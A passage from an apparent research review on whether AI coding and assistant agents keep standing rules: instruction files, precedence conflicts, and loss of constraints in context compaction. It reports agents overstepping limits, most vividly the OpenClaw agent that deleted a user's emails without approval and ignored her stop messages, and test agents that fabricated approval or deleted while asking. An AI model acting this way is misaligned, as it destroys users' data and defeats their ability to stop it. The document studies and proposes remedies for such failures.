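| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b in Qwen Code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next in Qwen Code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Newer models therefore still leave the marker out, even with the best wording. These rates aren't comparable with McMillan's because the tasks and counting methods differ, but the table suggests that McMillan varied the less important features. Rewording a single sentence moved compliance by 54 points on Sonnet 5, while no change to the layout of the files had a detectable effect on Sonnet 4.6. Giving a reason raised compliance on gpt-oss-120b but lowered it on Sonnet 5, so the best wording also differs between models.

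The 17.3% is less alarming than it looks for anyone who has written "never push to main", because the "never" sentence isn't a real prohibition. It asks the agent to add a comment, whereas "never push to main" asks it to leave something out. It also uses a double negative, which an agent could easily lose track of. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style, so they can't tell whether the style or the particular sentence made the difference.

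### More text or more rules

Anthropic advises users to keep each `CLAUDE.md` under 200 lines because longer files "reduce adherence". It says models have an "attention budget" and that every additional piece of text uses some of it. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company has also removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models.

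McMillan's result contradicts the advice for the lengths tested, which are realistic. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of instruction files, gives a median of 818 words per project, with a tenth of projects above 3,010. McMillan's 500-line file probably had about 3,000 words. A file of several thousand lines could still cause trouble.

Research that increased the number of rules also supports keeping files short. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must contain up to 500 given words. Each word counts as one instruction. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them.

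That figure is out of date. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI, published a rerun of the test in a blog post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It reproduced the old curves on three of the original models and then tried newer ones. Several of the newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. With 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them and Opus 4.7 included about half. Arize concludes that people can write much longer instructions. However, including a word is an unusually easy instruction to follow, because the list is itself a checklist for the report and the model needs to use each word only once.

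Rules of different kinds are harder to follow together. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, which has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Some rules required or banned particular words, while others set the number of paragraphs, the length, or the first word. Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models were also at or near zero with 80 rules.

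These figures make compliance look worse than it is, because an essay fails if it breaks even one rule. If Sonnet 5 had the same independent chance of following each rule, its results would imply a rate of about 99.4% per rule with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. GPT-5.5 also fails Arize's longest test by this all-or-nothing standard, since including 99% of 5,000 words leaves out 50. For someone with one serious prohibition among 40 rules, the rate for that rule matters, and a drop from 99.4% to 96.5% means the model breaks it nearly six times as often.

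More rules may also worsen the decline over a session. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews a benchmark called SEQUOR, which tests whether models follow constraints throughout 50-turn conversations. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several at once. Kutomanov notes that most such studies change other things along with the number of rules, such as their difficulty. In a more controlled test, GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, was told to replace particular words in a meaningless text. It could handle 37 or 38 of these rules at 95% accuracy, but only about half as many when every word needed replacing, so how often the rules apply matters as well as how many there are.

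McMillan's result doesn't contradict the IFScale line of work, because McMillan made the file longer and measured one rule, while the IFScale line gave the model more rules to satisfy in the same piece of writing. A long instruction file may be mostly text that doesn't compete with the rules that apply to a task. The census found descriptions of the project in 86.2% of instruction sets, and many of the rules in a file concern work outside the current task, such as a rule about database changes when the agent is fixing a date format.

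Deleting background from the consultant's file would save some money but probably wouldn't make the agent more likely to ask before emailing. Deleting other rules that apply at the same moment might make it more likely to ask. If she has also written "attach the invoice", "copy in the bookkeeper", "use the formal greeting" and "send reports by noon", the agent has to follow all of them when it prepares the email, and the deadline gives it a reason to send. None of these studies tested a few routine rules applying together with one requiring the agent to stop.

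## Rules that contradict an agent's habits or each other

An agent that obeys a rule might have acted the same way without it. McMillan avoided this problem by choosing a marker that agents never write unprompted, but many rules require things that agents sometimes do on their own, such as running the tests. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed team, measures how often agents follow rules that oppose their default behaviour.

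The benchmark has 60 coding items, each a small project with a series of user messages. Each item contains 25 to 35 rules, spread across the places where an agent receives instructions: the system prompt, a project file, the user's request, and the descriptions of tools and skills. (A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job, which the agent opens when it needs them.) Twelve models attempted every item three times. These 2,160 runs produced 37,616 verdicts on whether an agent had followed a rule, covering 256 different rules.

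### What agents do without the rule

Huang and colleagues gave nine models the tasks without the rule to see whether their work would satisfy it by default. They labeled a rule as agreeing with or opposing the default if at least five of the nine behaved the same way. For example, a request for a closing summary agrees with the default if most models write one unasked. A ban on extra documentation files opposes it, because models tend to produce such files when a task invites explanation. In the main experiment, two agents produced them despite a ban.

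The researchers then calculated accuracy on only the rules that oppose the default. For an agent a:

AP-Acc(a) = Σ z(a, i, r) / n(a), summed over the verdicts whose rule r is in P

In this formula, z(a, i, r) is 1 if agent a followed rule r in item i and 0 if the agent broke it, P is the set of rules that oppose the default, and n(a) is the number of verdicts agent a received on those rules. AP stands for "against prior", where "prior" is the researchers' term for the default behaviour. Ordinary accuracy is the same fraction over all rules.

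| Model | All rules | Rules against the default | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 76.7% | 71.7% | 5.1 |
| Hy3 | 76.2% | 70.8% | 5.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
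| MiniMax M2.7 | 73.6% | 67.7% | 5.9 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

Overall accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and accuracy on rules that go against the default ranged from 66.1% to 78.6%. Every model was less accurate on those rules than overall, by 5.8 points on average.

That average understates the difference between the two kinds of rule, because the "all rules" column includes the rules against the default, which account for about 52% of the verdicts. On average, the models broke roughly 28% of the rules against the default and 16% of the others, a difference of about 12 points.

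The test with the rule removed produced labels for only 287 of the 642 rules in the researchers' library. The other labels are less solid, and most of them came from earlier human-reviewed labelling. Of the verdicts that count towards AP-Acc, 44.1% rest on the test, 46.5% on the earlier labels and 9.4% on labels whose origin the researchers could no longer trace. When they used only the rules labelled by the test, the average gap between the two measures grew to 11.8 points, so the weaker labels don't seem to have caused the gap.

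### Verdicts that depend on the judge

The benchmark's main weakness is that GPT-5.2 decided 86.8% of the verdicts. A program alone decided the rest, for example by searching for a pattern or running a command. When the researchers had Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of 200 verdicts, both judges gave a clear answer on 116 and agreed on only 62.1% of those. Two judges giving random verdicts at the same overall rates would have agreed about 55% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.163.

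An earlier version of the automatic scoring did better, agreeing with human verdicts in 69.0% of 919 cases (kappa 0.515), but it still disagreed with them in almost a third.

The percentages in the table therefore show what GPT-5.2 accepted, and a stricter or more lenient judge could change them considerably. With the other judge, individual models' pass rates fell by as much as 40 points or rose by as much as 33, though each of these figures rests on few verdicts. The ranking is also uncertain because a model's accuracy on the same item varied by an average of 15.6 points across its three attempts, more than the 13.7 points between the best model and the worst. This evidence is too weak to support a choice between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

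The finding that agents do worse on rules that go against their defaults is better supported. Among the 5,013 verdicts that involved no judge, all 12 models again did worse on such rules, by an average of 13.1 points. A biased judge can't explain that difference. But these verdicts mostly cover rules that a program can check easily, so the larger gap may not apply to other rules.

### Why users' own rules are often the harder kind

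People often write a standing constraint because they disliked what the agent did by default. Anthropic and Cursor both recommend adding a rule when the agent repeats a mistake, and OpenAI's *Customization* gives similar advice: "If you leave the same feedback more than once, codify it." Anthropic says Claude Code's checkup command proposes cuts to a project's `CLAUDE.md`, removing what the agent can learn from the code and keeping pitfalls, reasons and "conventions that differ from tool defaults". A file maintained this way consists largely of rules that oppose the default, so its owner should expect compliance closer to the table's second column than its first.

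Even the second column may overstate compliance for such an owner. A rule can count as opposing the default even when four of the nine test models would have satisfied it unprompted, so some of the compliance is still coincidence. But the owner wrote her rule after watching her own agent do the wrong thing, perhaps several times.

Prohibitions against rare disasters usually agree with what an agent does by default. In most sessions an agent has no reason to delete the production database (the one that holds a company's live data), so "never delete the production database" has no effect. The agent's owner wrote the rule for the rare session in which deleting the database looks like the quickest way to fix an error. Similarly, "never push to main" has no effect while the agent works on a separate branch, but it conflicts with the obvious next step once the user says to ship the change. Huang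 and colleagues gave each rule one label, which can't represent a default that changes with the situation. Testing such a prohibition would require putting agents in the tempting situation repeatedly, with and without the rule.

### Doing too little and doing too much

Huang and colleagues found that agents failed 23.8% of the time on rules that require an action or set a minimum, 20.8% of the time on rules that forbid an action or set a maximum, and 9.4% of the time on rules that only express a preference.

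Per opportunity, agents omitted something about as often as they overstepped a limit. Omissions made up 77.1% of all failures mainly because the benchmark contained more than three times as many opportunities to omit something (27,306) as to overstep a limit (8,443).

This result seems to conflict with that of Yang and colleagues, who found that agents add a step to their work far more readily than they withdraw work already done. The results probably differ because the rules restrict the job to different degrees. The examples of prohibitions and limits in *Harness-IF* include bans on generated cache files and extra documentation, and caps on length. An agent can obey any of these and still finish the job, whereas the bans that Yang and colleagues tested ruled out the job itself. The 20.8% failure rate for prohibitions that leave the job possible is therefore weak evidence of how often agents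 break those that rule it out.

An approval rule is partly an "always" rule and partly a "never" rule. "Ask before emailing clients" requires the agent to ask and forbids it to send the email until someone has answered. An agent that sends the email without asking breaks both parts of the rule, but only the email does any damage.

### When instructions in two places disagree

Rules can also contradict each other. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues wrote four pairs of contradictory style rules. For example, one rule might ask for bullet points and the other for full paragraphs. They put the two rules in different places, such as the system prompt and the project file, and swapped them in half of the runs so that models' preference for one rule wouldn't skew the comparison between places. They made 916 runs with nine older models, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.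 A program decided which rule the agent had followed, so the doubts about the judge don't apply, and 889 runs had a clear winner.

The system prompt, the project file and the user's request tied for first, each with an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions came fourth (3.78) and skill descriptions last (4.56). The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each place a strength β and predicts the result of any pairing:

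P(A prevails over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The strengths were 0.65 for the project file, 0.60 for the user's request, 0.57 for the system prompt, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill descriptions. A project file would therefore prevail over a user's request about 51% of the time and over a skill description about 87% of the time.

When the researchers randomly resampled their models and rule pairs, this order held in 96.5% of the samples. However, only six of the nine models individually showed exactly this order, so it is a tendency across models that any one agent may not follow.

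The low rank of skill descriptions matters because Anthropic recommends moving multi-step procedures out of `CLAUDE.md` and into skills. Suppose a team moves its release procedure into a skill, including the rule about asking first, but the project file tells the agent to release after every merge. If the pattern for style rules carries over, the agent would usually follow the project file. A skill may still be a good place for a rule that nothing contradicts. In the main benchmark, agents followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 79.1% of those in project files, though these were different rules.

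In *OctoBench*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer preference when a user's request contradicted a project file. They ran eight models from late 2025 on 32 tasks from their benchmark for coding agents, each with one deliberate contradiction. Depending on the model, agents followed the request over the project file in 66.7% to 95.7% of runs, and the system prompt over the file in 61.1% to 94.4%. They showed no consistent preference between the request and the system prompt.

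Neither result is strong enough to outweigh the other. The percentages in *OctoBench* imply only about 20 runs per model for each of the two kinds of conflict that involve a project file, and a model judged which instruction the agent had followed. *Harness-IF* had more runs and mechanical scoring, but only four pairs of rules. The models also differed. Both results show that a user can't count on an agent to follow a project file when a request contradicts it.

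### The order of precedence that makers document

Makers of agent software state which instructions take precedence, but mostly for conflicts between files. In Codex and Cursor, a project's rules override the user's own, and an `AGENTS.md` file in a subdirectory overrides those in the directories above it. Cursor also puts team rules above both project and user rules. Claude Code has no fixed order.

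Anthropic has twice changed its description of which instruction files take precedence. In September 2025 it told users that files "higher in the hierarchy" take precedence and that more specific files build on them. By April 2026 it said that more specific locations take precedence over broader ones. It no longer says this about user and project rules. Users who arranged their files according to either earlier description may be relying on an order that Anthropic no longer claims.

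The experiments don't test these orders, because neither benchmark included conflicts between user-level and project-level files, or between a nested file and its parent. McMillan's contradicting `AGENTS.md` had no measurable effect, but that was only one rule in one arrangement. The results cast some doubt on OpenAI's explanation that nearer files win because they come later in the prompt, since the user's request comes last and only tied for first in *Harness-IF*.

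Writing the exception into the rule is more dependable. OpenAI does this in its example of a nested file for a payments service, which begins "Use `make test-payments` instead of `npm test`." The line names the instruction it replaces, so the model doesn't have to infer from the text's position which one applies.

Giving precedence to the nearest file also works better for conventions than for prohibitions. A payments team knows best how to run its own tests, but if the company forbids changing security keys without notice, a file in a subdirectory shouldn't be able to override that. Cursor's order of precedence protects such a prohibition if it is a team rule. For Claude Code, Anthropic offers an organization-wide instruction file that individual users can't exclude, but recommends permission settings for anything an organization needs to enforce.

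These orders also leave out conflicts between a file and something else. As Xu and Wu point out, Claude Code's documentation doesn't cover a file that contradicts the project's code. When a file conflicts with the user's current request, "explicit user chat prompts override everything," according to the official AGENTS.md website. *System Prompt of Codex*, a copy that a third party published, also puts the user's direct instructions ahead of those in `AGENTS.md`. Anthropic's page on instruction files doesn't specify which takes priority.

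### "Ask before deploying" and "finish the deployment"

Suppose a programmer's instruction file contains the line "Ask before deploying" (putting a new version of the software into use). Later she types "finish the deployment". The agent completes every remaining step except the deployment command.

On one reading, the request overrides the rule and the agent should deploy. The user wrote both, and the request is newer, more specific, and names the action the rule covers. She has also arguably given the approval the rule requires, so a further question would only annoy her. But if every request that mentions deployment counts as approval, the rule protects her only from deployments she never asked for.

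On the other reading, the request sets the goal and the rule controls the last step. The agent should prepare everything, tell her which version is about to go where, and wait. This satisfies both instructions, which suggests that they don't conflict. It also lets her consider anything she didn't know when she typed the request. For example, if a test failed along the way, her approval from an hour earlier doesn't obviously cover a version with a known fault.

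Asking is safer because an unnecessary question takes the user a few seconds, while an unwanted deployment may take a service offline for its customers. But if she has left the agent to work overnight, a question at midnight delays the release until morning. Asking too often may also lead her to approve requests without reading them.

Who wrote the rule also matters. If it is in her own user-level file, she is entitled to waive it. If her team put it in the project file because a colleague once deployed at the wrong moment, her request may not be enough, and a policy of "user prompts override everything" would let any team member cancel a safeguard the others rely on. The agent usually can't tell which case applies, because the line reads the same in both files.

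The conflicts that researchers have tested don't show whether an agent would deploy when asked or stop for approval first. The four pairs of instructions in *Harness-IF* are mutually exclusive and concern style, so an agent has to pick one, and its choice has no serious consequences. None includes an irreversible action or a rule that the user can satisfy by giving approval. Ding and colleagues likewise recorded which of two instructions the agent followed, with no category for an agent that does the work and then asks. They found that agents usually follow the request, which may mean that agents would deploy, but agents may also treat a conflict over deployment with more care than one over formatting. An experiment to find out would have to include approval rules and requests that name the restricted action, and count how often the agent stops.

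Until someone runs it, she can remove the ambiguity herself. If she means the second reading, she could write "Ask immediately before every deployment, even when I have told you to deploy." If she means the first, she could add "A direct request to deploy counts as approval." Nobody has measured how much either wording helps. In Claude Code she can also put the deployment command under an "ask" rule in the permission settings, so the agent software stops for confirmation however the model interprets her request. A "deny" rule is stricter. According to Anthropic, the user's intent can't override it, so a request to "finish the deployment" would fail until she changed the setting.

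## A "wait for my approval" instruction lost in a summary

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that an AI agent had deleted email from her inbox after she told it to wait. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions from her phone through a chat app. Willison (2026) quotes her posts on his blog. She had told the agent to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." In her first post, she paraphrased this as "confirm before acting."

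In an exchange that PC Gamer reproduces, she told another user that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and reading it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote.

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued until she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes. Krebs on Security (2026), a security journalist's news site, gives the same account.

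The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails, a figure that comes from the agent's own reply to Yue. It's unclear how many she lost for good, since people can often recover messages from an archive or trash folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

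Yue's explanation fits the events, but it is her own diagnosis, which the news reports took from her posts. It also can't explain why the agent ignored her stop messages, because she sent those after the compaction. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, other users told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, a message containing only the word "stop". All of her messages contained other words, so the software may have treated them as ordinary conversation.

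When she asked the agent what had happened, it acknowledged breaking her instruction and wrote a new rule in its memory file, `MEMORY.md`. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the rule: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute".

### From "suggest deletions" to "delete promotional email"

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a test inbox of 460 emails. The agent and the summarizer were both gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One of their sessions went as follows:

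1. The user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to".
2. The agent listed the emails in pages of up to 25, and each page added the full text of those emails to the context. The whole inbox came to about 157,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.
3. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the agent software had the model summarize the conversation so that the work could continue.
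4. The summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. It left out the instruction to wait.
5. The software replaced the conversation with the summary, and a scripted user told the agent to continue. The agent deleted ten emails.

The agent didn't decide to disobey at any of these steps. The words "don't act until I tell you to" limited it to making suggestions. Without them, a list of newsletters to suggest for deletion looks like a list of newsletters to delete, and "keep going" looks like permission to delete them. The rest of the summary can be accurate, so the agent has no sign that anything is missing.

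The summarization prompt was the one OpenClaw uses, known as the Pi prompt. It has a heading for "Constraints & Preferences", but only a quarter of the summaries kept the rule.

Wang and colleagues produced 20 summaries and continued from each with five different phrases, such as "Continue" and "Go on", for a total of 100 sessions. No agent had deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted email in 30 of the sessions afterwards. They did so in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it (8%). Because the sessions share 20 summaries, they provide less evidence than 100 independent sessions would.

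In another 100 sessions, the scripted user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted email in 13 of them. In one, it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and acted on that. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails. Even when the user repeats the rule, the agent is also reading a summary that already describes deletion as its job.

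### How often summaries keep a rule

Wang and colleagues call this kind of instruction a *side constraint*, which is a user's requirement or preference about how to carry out a task. It still applies to later steps in the session, but unlike a standing constraint, it need not outlast the session. Removing it leaves the goal intact but changes which actions are acceptable.

For a larger test, the researchers wrote 15 side constraints. Some limited what the agent could do or which information it could use, and others concerned how it worked, how it chose between equally good options, or the form of its replies. The researchers inserted each constraint at the start of 50 long conversations, giving 750 cases for each summarizing method in each of three settings. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint, and it agreed with a human reader on all 50 cases they both checked.

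The table shows the share of rules that survived. "Anthropic" refers to the company's default compaction prompt, which has no heading for constraints. The GPT-5.4-mini rows come from a smaller test with conversations of 220,000 tokens, and the other rows come from conversations of 100,000 tokens.

| Model and prompt that wrote the summary | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
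| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The study's headline figure is that 17% of rules survived on average. This average includes two methods that delete text instead of summarizing it, and they kept almost none of the rules. Without those methods, the average is about 23%, but results ranged from 0% to 98%, so no single figure describes them well.

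The chat setting was the hardest and the least natural. To reach 100,000 tokens, the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations, so a rule at the start had little to do with most of what followed. The research sessions were single, continuous tasks, except in the GPT-5.4-mini test, which joined two. The open-weight models still lost at least four fifths of the rules in the research sessions.

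Rules survived more often in shorter conversations, with rates of about 90% in some tests at 10,000 tokens. They also survived more often when the user stated them later. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt in the tool-use setting, the survival rate was 36% for a rule in the first message, 57% for one in the middle and 80% for one in the last message. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised the survival rate from 24% to 38% for rules that weren't already worded to cover the rest of the session. Users usually give an approval rule at the start, before the agent does anything, which is where rules survived least often.

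To see how the loss affects behaviour, the researchers asked a model to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it. They calculated what they call effective retention:

ER = (c_summary − c_none) / (c_restated − c_none)

Here c_summary is the compliance rate when the model has only the summary, c_none is the rate with the full conversation and no rule, and c_restated is the rate when the rule follows the summary. For gpt-oss-120b with the Anthropic prompt in the tool-use setting, these were 58.5%, 46.1% and 98.3%:

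ER = (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) ≈ 0.24

The summary therefore preserved about a quarter of the rule's possible effect. Compaction doesn't account for the whole gap between 58.5% and 98.3%, however, because compliance was only 65.1% even with the whole conversation in context and the rule at its start. Distance alone had weakened the rule considerably, as it may have done in McMillan's long coding sessions.

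Two-option questions are an artificial test because a model can often pick the right answer by luck. For six of the rules, the researchers instead let the model write a reply or call a tool such as `send_email`. The model followed the rule in 31.8% of cases with the summary alone, 73.4% with the full conversation and 99.7% with the rule added after the summary.

### What agents do after the rule has gone

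In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured violations directly. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work followed, and then a request that the agent could most easily fulfil by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call, for example by comparing the recipient's address with the permitted domain. Seven models attempted each of the nine tasks three times under each condition.

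| Model | No rule given | Rule in context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The agents broke the rule only when the summary had dropped it. Three models judged, by majority vote, whether the rule was still in the summary in 81 sessions after compaction. Agents broke it in none of the 18 sessions where it remained and in 40% of the 63 where it was missing. The judges often disagreed, and one classified every rule as lost. But the 40% is close to the 47% for agents that were never given the rule, as one would expect if dropping a rule from the summary has much the same effect as never stating it.

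Chen also says that compacting a rule can be worse than never giving it, because DeepSeek broke 59% of the rules after compaction and 37% when it was never given them. With 27 sessions in each condition, that difference could easily be chance.

Rule violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after its own summaries in the main test, but it did in 53% of sessions when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's violation rate was 93% with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's. Each combination had only 15 sessions, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A company that switches only its summary model, perhaps to a cheaper one, may therefore change how well its agents keep rules.

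The losses also depended on the kind of rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules particular to an organization, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write only in English, but by 6 points for rules that the models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. "Ask before emailing clients" is the first kind of rule. Sending a client a finished report is ordinary helpful behaviour, so an agent that has lost the rule has no default tendency to ask first.

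These summaries were unusually short because Chen set a tight word limit. When the limit grew from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. But each session in the main test had only one compaction. With four in a row, violations reached 78%.

### Why task scores don't show the loss

A developer who tested compaction on ordinary benchmarks would probably conclude that it does little harm. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on three sets of long tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. They varied the point at which compaction was triggered from 380,000 tokens down to 160,000, which raised GPT-5.4's average from about 2 compactions per run to 15. Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed.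 The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower on the research papers when compaction came early, with 0.38 at the earliest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or later.

In these benchmarks, the goal is fixed, no user intervenes, and the agent's progress is on disk. An agent that has forgotten which functions it wrote can check the files, but it can't recover "don't use the internet" that way, because that instruction was only in the conversation. Losing the instruction doesn't necessarily lower the score, since an agent that downloads the original program instead of rebuilding it may pass more tests.

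The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original or wrapped around it. On average, the first summary in a run was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a lost rule doesn't usually come back. Part of the increase may reflect which models were still running, because the two GPT models wrote summaries most often and also dropped the most rules per summary (2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 1.76 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.51 for Opus 4.6). The models were explicitly told to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist" in their summaries.

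Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real coding sessions in which people had worked with Claude Code. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and checked each against the next summary. The summaries had lost 19% overall, but the losses were uneven:

- 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build
- 35.9% of process instructions, such as "pause for review between phases"
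- 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch X"

With a second model as judge, the overall loss rate was higher, at 24.5%, but the contrast was the same. Approval rules and prohibitions fall into the two categories with heavy losses. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the limits.

Even in those categories, nearly two thirds of the constraints survived, far more than the 17% that Wang and colleagues report. The real sessions are a better guide to what Claude Code users should expect, because their constraints concerned the work at hand. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into conversations about other things and mostly tested small open-weight models. But when they examined 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%, so the choice of summarizer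 matters too.

There is only weak evidence that lost rules lead to more violations in ordinary work. In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 lost constraints that later became relevant (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%), a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.28). Half of the lost constraints never came up again. For process instructions alone, agents violated 4 of 7 lost constraints and 3 of 19 preserved ones, which is suggestive, but the sample is very small. In the program-rebuilding tasks, agents broke lost rules about twice as often as preserved ones, but both rates were below 1%, and this difference could also be due to chance. For Opus 4.6, 10 of the 12 runs with a violation had one before any compaction.

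These results don't contradict the increase from 0% to 30% in Chen's experiment, because every session in that experiment ended with a request that invited a violation. In ordinary work, losing a rule does no harm until something invites a violation. In Yue's case, this happened immediately, because the rule restrained the same action that the rest of her request pointed towards.

### A rule in the conversation and a rule in a file

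If Yue's instruction had been in a file that the agent software reloads after compaction, as Claude Code does with a project's root `CLAUDE.md`, it wouldn't have needed to survive in the summary. An instruction file in a subdirectory is less safe, because Claude Code doesn't reload it until the agent opens that folder again. Suppose the consultant keeps "ask before emailing clients" in the instruction file of her correspondence folder. If compaction happens just before the agent sends the report, and the agent doesn't need to open that folder again, it will send the email without the rule in its context.

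Tom's Hardware reports that the contents of OpenClaw's `MEMORY.md` also effectively survive compaction. The rule the agent saved there after the incident is therefore less likely to be lost than the original instruction was.

Even when a rule is saved as a memory, the software has to supply it to the model again. Chen gave three models the same rules in different parts of the context and then compacted the conversation. Violations rose by 50 points for a rule in a user's message and by 45 points for one in a memory entry that the software summarized along with everything else. They didn't rise for a rule in the system message, which the software left intact.

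Reloading a file restores the text of a rule but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In 13 sessions, an agent deleted email even after the user had repeated the rule, although a line in a reloaded file might work better or worse than a repeated message.

Files also suit lasting rules better than temporary ones. "Ask before emailing clients" is meant to last, so the consultant loses nothing by writing it down permanently. "Don't send Hartmann anything until I've checked the figures" will be out of date by the afternoon, and few people would edit an instruction file for it. Yue's instruction was temporary too. She could have put it in a file, but she would have had to think of compaction beforehand and delete the line afterwards.

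### Keeping constraints outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the summarizer to preserve every constraint. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence saying this to the Anthropic prompt in the chat setting, the share of rules that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3. This was a large improvement, but most rules were still lost.

Storing constraints separately worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message for lasting constraints and adds any it finds to a list, which the software attaches to the end of every summary. The list contained 93.7% of the rules in the tool-use setting, 95.1% in research and 90.3% in chat. Compliance on the two-option questions rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. The extra processing took 0.03 seconds for a research session with one user message and at most about 13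 seconds for a chat with hundreds.

The small model missed rules about actions most often. It caught 88.2% of them, compared with 97.1% of preferences, so roughly one in eight action rules was still missing from the list.

The extractor might also have missed the instruction that prompted the study. The small model is told to ignore instructions for the current task and keep only those that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several messages later. "Don't act until I tell you to", said about one inbox, could easily fail that test. In the inbox experiment, the researchers tried repeating the rule but did not try the extractor.

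Withdrawn rules could also cause trouble. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the system adds new constraints to the list and skips duplicates. If the user later says "go ahead and delete them", the list would still include the instruction to wait, while the permission could be lost in the next summary. The agent would then ask again, which is annoying but much less harmful than deleting without approval.

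Chen tested a similar remedy called constraint pinning, in which the software exempts the rule from compaction and reinserts its exact wording each time. Violations fell from 30% to 0% across all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a conversation of 10,000 tokens or more. Pinning also worked when the relevant rule was among 15 others.

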